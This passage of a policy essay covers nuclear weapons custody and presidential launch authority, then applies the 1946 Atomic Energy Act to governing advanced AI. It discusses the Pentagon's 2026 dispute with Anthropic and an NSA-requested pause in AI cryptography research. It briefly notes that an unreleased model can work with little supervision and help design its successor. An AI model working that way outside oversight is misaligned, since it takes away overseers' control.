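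The lock restores part of what custody had provided, because a person holding the weapon again lacks something he needs to use it. It also avoids most of the delay, since a code can be sent by radio in seconds, whereas a core had to be flown. Kenney's five days in 1948 would have been far too long against missiles that cross the Atlantic in half an hour.

Military command centres, rather than a separate civilian agency, keep the codes that unlock the weapons and send them out with an authenticated order. The President carries a card that proves who he is, but he does not unlock the weapons himself. The locks therefore protect well against a rogue pilot, a thief or an ally acting alone, but much less against the senior officers who control the codes, and not at all against the President.

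The locks also depend on the people who set them. The services were slow to accept them, and the Navy's missile submarines could launch without a code from outside the boat until the 1990s. Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, said that for years the Strategic Air Command set the unlocking codes for its Minuteman missiles to a row of zeros so that nothing would delay a launch. The Air Force has denied this.

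### Who holds what today

The Department of Energy inherited the Commission's work on weapons in 1977. Its National Nuclear Security Administration designs, builds, repairs and dismantles nuclear warheads. The armed forces hold the finished weapons and the missiles, submarines and aircraft that carry them. A warhead returns to the Energy Department when it needs major work or reaches the end of its life. The Energy and Defense departments coordinate through a joint Nuclear Weapons Council, and the President approves the size of the stockpile each year, as he did under the Act of 1946.

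The President also has sole authority to order the use of nuclear weapons. The Republic of Agora (2025) describes how he would probably exercise it. Advisers would brief him on whether the weapons could achieve the military aim, and on the diplomatic and legal consequences of using them. He would likely hear from the Secretary of Defense, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs and the relevant commanders, and perhaps from allies. He would then send his order through the White House situation room or the communications equipment that travels with him.

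The President's order to launch is valid without the consent of these advisers or any other official. *The President and the Bomb* explains that the Secretary of Defense does not have to agree to a launch, although many people believe otherwise. The Secretary passes on the order or helps to carry it out. Officers must refuse a plainly illegal order, but how that would work in practice is unclear. At a Senate hearing in November 2017, Robert Kehler, a retired general who had commanded the nuclear forces, said he would have questioned an order he thought unlawful, but could not say exactly what would have happened next.

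### Whether one person should decide

Truman kept the decision for himself because he distrusted the military's eagerness to use the bomb. Critics of sole authority now worry more about the President than about the military. He might be mistaken, drunk, ill or reckless, and no one else has a legal right to stop him. They also argue that starting a nuclear war is plainly going to war, and that the Constitution gives Congress the power to decide that.

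Defenders reply that time is too short for anything else. A President who learns of a missile attack may have less than ten minutes to respond before the warheads arrive, and a committee might not assemble in time. They add that an enemy who doubted whether the United States could decide in time would be harder to deter, which is close to the reasoning of NSC-30. Dividing authority too widely could also give the wrong people a veto in a crisis.

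The shortage of time is a strong argument for the president's sole authority over retaliation. It is a much weaker argument for sole authority over first use, because the United States could usually choose when to strike. Most reform proposals are therefore limited to first use. Senator Edward Markey and Representative Ted Lieu introduced a bill in 2016 that would forbid first use unless Congress had declared war and expressly authorised a nuclear strike. They have reintroduced it several times, but Congress has not passed it. Richard Betts and Matthew Waxman of Columbia University proposed a lighter check in 2018. The Secretary of Defense would have to certify that the order was genuine, and the Attorney General that it was lawful.

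The lighter proposal seems easier to defend because it would add minutes rather than weeks and would not require a public debate that warned the target. But the President appoints both officials and can dismiss them, so the proposal would guard better against confusion or a sudden impulse than against a determined President with loyal subordinates. The bill would be a stronger barrier, but a President might ignore it, arguing that Congress cannot limit his powers as Commander in Chief. Courts have never settled that question for nuclear weapons.

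A preemptive strike is a hard case between first use and retaliation. If intelligence suggested that an enemy was about to launch, a President might want to strike first to destroy the missiles on the ground. That would count as first use, but the President would have almost as little time to decide as in retaliation, and the chance of error would be much greater. A second opinion would be most valuable in this case, but also most likely to come too late.

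Sole authority rests on executive directives, so a President could require a second official's agreement without asking Congress, but a successor could drop the requirement in the same way.

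## What the 1946 transfer offers as a model for advanced AI

The most useful part of the Atomic Energy Act for AI is its division of decisions among the President, Congress and a civilian commission. Its rules on ownership and custody are much harder to copy, because the government already owned the atomic programme, while private companies build most advanced AI. In 2026 the US government clashed with some of those companies over matters the Act had tried to settle. The Pentagon had a dispute with one over how the armed forces could use its model, and the National Security Agency reportedly asked three to pause a line of research.

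### Who should build advanced AI

Calls for a state AI project usually invoke the Manhattan Project rather than the civilian Atomic Energy Commission that replaced it. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, urged a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people at every kind of mental work. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) quotes this recommendation and examines what would follow if the government put AGI development into a single project under its direct control, which it could do without formally nationalising AI companies.

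The Genesis Mission, which President Trump launched by executive order in November 2025, is much more modest, although the order also invoked the Manhattan Project. Trump directed the Department of Energy to combine its laboratories' computers and data into a platform for using AI in science. AI companies kept control of their own models.

Supporters of a state project can point out that private companies now develop powerful AI with very little government oversight. A President would at least answer to voters for a public project. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) adds that slowing or halting the work might be simpler with fewer developers to coordinate. In August 1945, for example, Truman could stop the atomic attacks within a day because one organisation had all the bombs.

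But other countries would probably see such a project as an attempt to build a weapon against them, as *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* acknowledges. Stalin ordered a crash atomic programme within weeks of Hiroshima. A careless or insecure project might also leave the country less safe than private development would, because thieves could steal the best work from one place.

A state project would also concentrate power in whoever directed it. The Manhattan Project needed tens of thousands of workers, and after the war a President who wanted to use a bomb still depended on custodians, assembly teams and aircrews. Any of them could in principle have refused an unlawful order. If AI systems did most of this work, a President might no longer need the cooperation of people who could object, resign or tell Congress, and appointing a civilian to direct the project would not change that.

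*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) considers a fully state-run project very unlikely because of the cost, the legal challenges and the government's lack of capacity. The main law available, the Defense Production Act, is designed to make companies fill government orders first, and it does not come close to letting officials run the companies. The paper argues for a partnership between American companies, the US government and its allies. It says that allies would share the cost, and that a joint project would be harder to misuse than one country's secret programme and would allow more open debate.

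Those allies should remember how quickly Britain lost its wartime rights over the bomb. As partners in an AI laboratory, they would want their own rights set out in a published treaty that each legislature had approved.

A wider international laboratory would come closer to the Acheson–Lilienthal plan. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a review of this literature, finds that Emery-Xu and colleagues explicitly revive the plan's idea of international control, but that researchers mostly take the Baruch Plan's failure as a warning. Boudreaux and colleagues, for example, argue that rivals will not accept a scheme as fair if it locks in one country's technological lead. Molotov made the same complaint in 1946, and China could make it about an alliance that left it out. Zaidi and Dafoe, in their 2021 study of the Baruch Plan, draw the more hopeful lesson that radical proposals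 can widen the range of arrangements people will consider.

Even a modest international body may take a long time to create. A historian of the International Atomic Energy Agency notes in RWTH Aachen's *Can nuclear history serve as a laboratory* that the first such authority was not set up until more than a decade after the war. She adds that Eisenhower proposed it partly to make nuclear technology respectable despite its risks. Governments offering to regulate AI internationally may likewise want to promote their own industries.

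Those who would leave the work to private laboratories tend to prefer a later law as their model. The National Interest (2025) praises the 1954 revision of the Act, which let companies develop nuclear technology commercially under federal regulation, and credits it with keeping the United States ahead in both civilian and military uses. Poneman (2024), in *Putting the Department of Energy into AI and Vice Versa*, favours the contracting system that began with DuPont and Union Carbide. Companies and universities still run the Department of Energy's 17 national laboratories under federal supervision, and the department has almost 80 years of experience protecting secrets.

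A licensed company has much more freedom than a contractor. It chooses its own products, though it has to satisfy a regulator, while a contractor carries out a task the government has set. Licensing would disrupt the present industry least and is probably the most practical of these arrangements for now. Its main weakness is that the regulator would depend on the companies for much of its knowledge, just as the first commissioners depended on veterans of the Manhattan Project.

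### How the Act's division of decisions would apply

None of these arrangements by itself determines which decisions managers may make. A training run is the long computation that produces an AI model, which is stored as a file of numbers called the weights. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model. The table matches the main decisions in an AI project with the closest ones in the 1946 Act.

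| Decision about AI | Closest decision in the Act | Who would decide on the Act's pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Starting a large training run | How much fissionable material to produce | The President sets a yearly limit, and managers choose the runs within it |
| Using a model inside the laboratory | Research with fissionable material | The commission |
| Releasing a model | Licensing a new civilian use | The commission, after a report to Congress and a 90-day wait |
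| Holding the weights | Custody of finished bombs | The commission, unless the President directs otherwise |
| Publishing findings | Releasing restricted data | The commission |

The rule that the President must consent to bomb production each year is the easiest to adapt. A President could not sensibly judge the design of a training run, but could decide how much risk the country should accept from larger runs. Requiring consent every year would make an elected official reconsider that risk as the models improved.

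The Act fits AI companies' internal use of their own models much less well. Plutonium in a laboratory did nothing until someone put it in a bomb or a reactor, but an unreleased model can already write software and help to design its successor. A company that lets such a model work with little supervision is accepting a risk on behalf of people outside the company. At least for the most capable models, that makes the decision political, although it looks like a routine matter for managers.

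The 90-day wait would be hard to keep. According to a source in Geo News' *US NSA weighing restrictions on AI-powered cryptography work* (2026), a Reuters report, some estimates put Chinese models only 90 days behind American ones. If those estimates are right, waiting that long before each release could erase American companies' whole lead in products on sale, though they could keep developing new models during the wait.

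The proposals for AI divide these decisions differently. In a state project, officials would control training, internal use and the weights. The project's director would probably make most of those decisions, as Groves did, unless a law reserved some of them for the President or Congress. Under licensing on the 1954 pattern, political bodies would set the conditions, and company managers would keep the weights and decide, within those conditions, when to train or release a model. In an allied partnership, the member governments would have to agree on the largest decisions and leave daily operations to the companies.

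AI proposals borrow most directly from the 1946 Act's controls on publication. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) is a draft treaty meant to stop anyone from building AI far more capable than people. It would restrict research that materially advances such AI or makes the treaty harder to verify, and it cites restricted data as a precedent. Researchers and their managers could no longer decide for themselves whether to do this work. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) also calls the Act a ready precedent for controlling sensitive AI research, but stresses that the government must stay within the law.

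The US government already intervenes in the release of some AI models. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the National Security Agency (NSA) examines unreleased models more closely than the public knew, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. VandeHei compares this to "a secret regulatory regime," though he approves of the government's handling of AI and encryption. The 1946 Act publicly named the body that could license a new use of atomic energy, whereas voters today cannot tell which models the government has stopped or why.

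### Where the comparison breaks down

Congress could transfer the atomic plants with a single law because the Army already had them. To take over AI development, the government would first have to buy the companies, seize them or persuade them to work under contract. The companies also have customers, investors and foreign staff, none of whom Groves had to consider.

Bombs could also be counted, but nobody can count the copies of an AI model in the same way, because copying the weights leaves the original in place. The staff at Argonne could see that their bottle of uranium was missing, but a company might not notice that someone had copied the weights.

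A President could reserve for himself the single act of using a bomb, but no official could approve each of the millions of requests an AI model may handle in a day. Political bodies would instead have to write rules in advance about permitted purposes, and whoever interpreted those rules would have wide discretion.

The usual reply to these objections is that advanced AI also needs scarce equipment. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024) argues that large language models, like nuclear explosions, depend on finite physical inputs. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* replies that AI has no equivalent of plutonium or enriched uranium, but accepts that computing power comes closest. One company, TSMC in Taiwan, dominates production of the most advanced chips. The weights of unreleased models are also stored in relatively few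 places, so a government could set security rules for the companies that hold them.

The concentration of chips is a good reason to think governments could limit large training runs. It is less useful for controlling an existing model, because running a copy takes far less computing power than training the original did. Civilian custody of the atomic bomb worked as a safeguard because military officers could not make another core themselves. Separate custody of a model's weights could work the same way only until a copy leaked.

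### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic makes the AI model Claude, which US defence and intelligence agencies have used since 2024. Its terms for the Pentagon, now officially the Department of War, forbade mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the department asked the company to accept "all lawful uses". The undisputed facts appear in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). At a meeting on 24 February 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth called the company's concerns "understandable" but said that other suppliers would never have a veto over the department. He said that if Anthropic did not agree within three days, he would either label it a supply-chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide Claude without restrictions.

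Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, writing that how the military fights "belongs to YOUR COMMANDER-IN-CHIEF." Hegseth formally labelled the company a supply-chain risk on 3 March, which restricted other defence contractors from using Claude in their work for the department.

The Pentagon argues that elected leaders and their appointees should decide how the country fights. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that a supplier on which military operations depend creates uncertainty if it keeps control over lawful uses. After an Anthropic executive questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad, a senior Pentagon official concluded that the company might disable its software. Anthropic suggested that this was a misunderstanding.

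Anthropic accepted that the department makes military decisions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that existing law was not written for the surveillance AI makes possible. He also offered to help the department move to another supplier. The court noted that the department had vetted the company for 18 months and given it Top Secret clearance while these restrictions were in force, which counts against the claim that the restrictions made Anthropic a security risk.

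The argument about reliability is technical, so a developer has some claim to be heard on it, but the limits of surveillance are a political question. Anthropic's terms would have let a company help set those limits, while "all lawful uses" would have left them to the executive branch wherever Congress had not yet passed a law. Legislation on AI surveillance and autonomous weapons would address both sides' concerns better than a contract could.

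The dispute also shows that a developer can influence a model without custody of it. Anthropic could not see how the department used Claude or technically enforce its terms. The federal appeals court in Washington still found a risk in the company's power to shape each new version through training, because the department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber," according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026). The 1946 Act has no clause for this kind of control, since a bomb's builders could not change how it worked by supplying a later version.

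The courts have split. On 27 August the California court ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its criticism, denied it a proper hearing, and misused the procurement law it relied on. The court accepted that the department could choose any supplier it liked. On 25 September the Washington court upheld a separate designation, made under a broader 2018 law, by two votes to one. The majority held that the risk depended on "what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it," so the government did not have to prove bad motives.

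Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She thought the 2018 law targeted sabotage and did not cover a contractor's honest enforcement of restrictions the government disliked. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that at the hearing in May she had called the designation "a spectacular overreach," while her colleagues stressed how unpredictable AI models are. That unpredictability is a reason for caution, but the department conceded in California that it applies to every supplier's model.

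On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* listed the case as ongoing in mid-November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects the full court to agree, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. Meanwhile, the designation under the 2018 law stands.

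### The pause in cryptography research

The other dispute is about research rather than use. Encryption, which keeps messages and payments private, relies on mathematical problems that no known method can solve in a reasonable time. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI separately found weaknesses in some of this mathematics while testing unreleased models, and reported them to the government. According to VandeHei, the companies had not broken encryption but believed they plausibly could with enough computing power. Some intelligence officials feared that China might steal the work, and the administration asked the companies to pause it.

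Two unnamed sources told Reuters that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had all paused work at the NSA's request, Geo News reported on 7 December. One said Anthropic's work had been on hold since October, and both said Google's had nearly stopped in November. But VandeHei had written a day earlier that it was unclear whether every company had complied.

In their joint statement of 5 December, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said they had restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models, and withheld their methods. They were also adding safeguards to stop their models from helping to develop new attacks. They announced no pause and defended the research, arguing that finding weaknesses early gives defenders time to act. They also cited the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser's view that slowing legitimate work will not stop adversaries from making similar discoveries.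 The next day OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, sounded closer to the government, calling code-breaking research a "huge national security issue" and saying the government was right to decide how companies conduct it.

The NSA is considering stricter rules that might require people in the AI industry to have government security clearances for sensitive cryptography and might give the agency the first look at any significant finding. The rules would also make it harder for commercial users to search for weaknesses with AI. Reuters could not establish whether these would be formal requirements or who would enforce them.

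A clearance rule would resemble the restricted data system, and could have the same effect on researchers outside the government. One of the Reuters sources said that some foreign cryptographers might lose access to their own work if officials classified it. Christopher Soghoian, a cybersecurity expert, thinks the effort will fail because foreign companies will do what American ones cannot. "There is no way to maintain a monopoly over math," he said. The government tried to control many advanced encryption programs in the 1990s and failed.

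Bush and Conant made a similar point about physics in 1944, and events proved them right within five years. But even a short delay may be valuable here. Websites and banks can move to newer encryption standards that use different mathematics and do not have these weaknesses. Anthropic and OpenAI now plan to move their systems by the first half of 2027. If a pause keeps criminals from obtaining an attack until most systems have moved, it will have been worth a few months of lost research. An indefinite pause is much harder to justify, because foreign laboratories may find the same weaknesses while American researchers are not working on them.

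A different objection is that the government imposed the pause through a private request to the companies, which gives Congress nothing to vote on and the courts little to review. An elected President is at the top of the chain of command, as Roosevelt was during the war. The NSA is part of the Defense Department, but it also answers to Jay Clayton, the civilian Director of National Intelligence, whom Trump put in charge of a federal AI task force in October, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The public, however, learned of the request only from leaks, although the government did warn people on 2 December to replace vulnerable encryption. If the NSA turns its proposals into published rules, Congress and the courts will be able to examine them.
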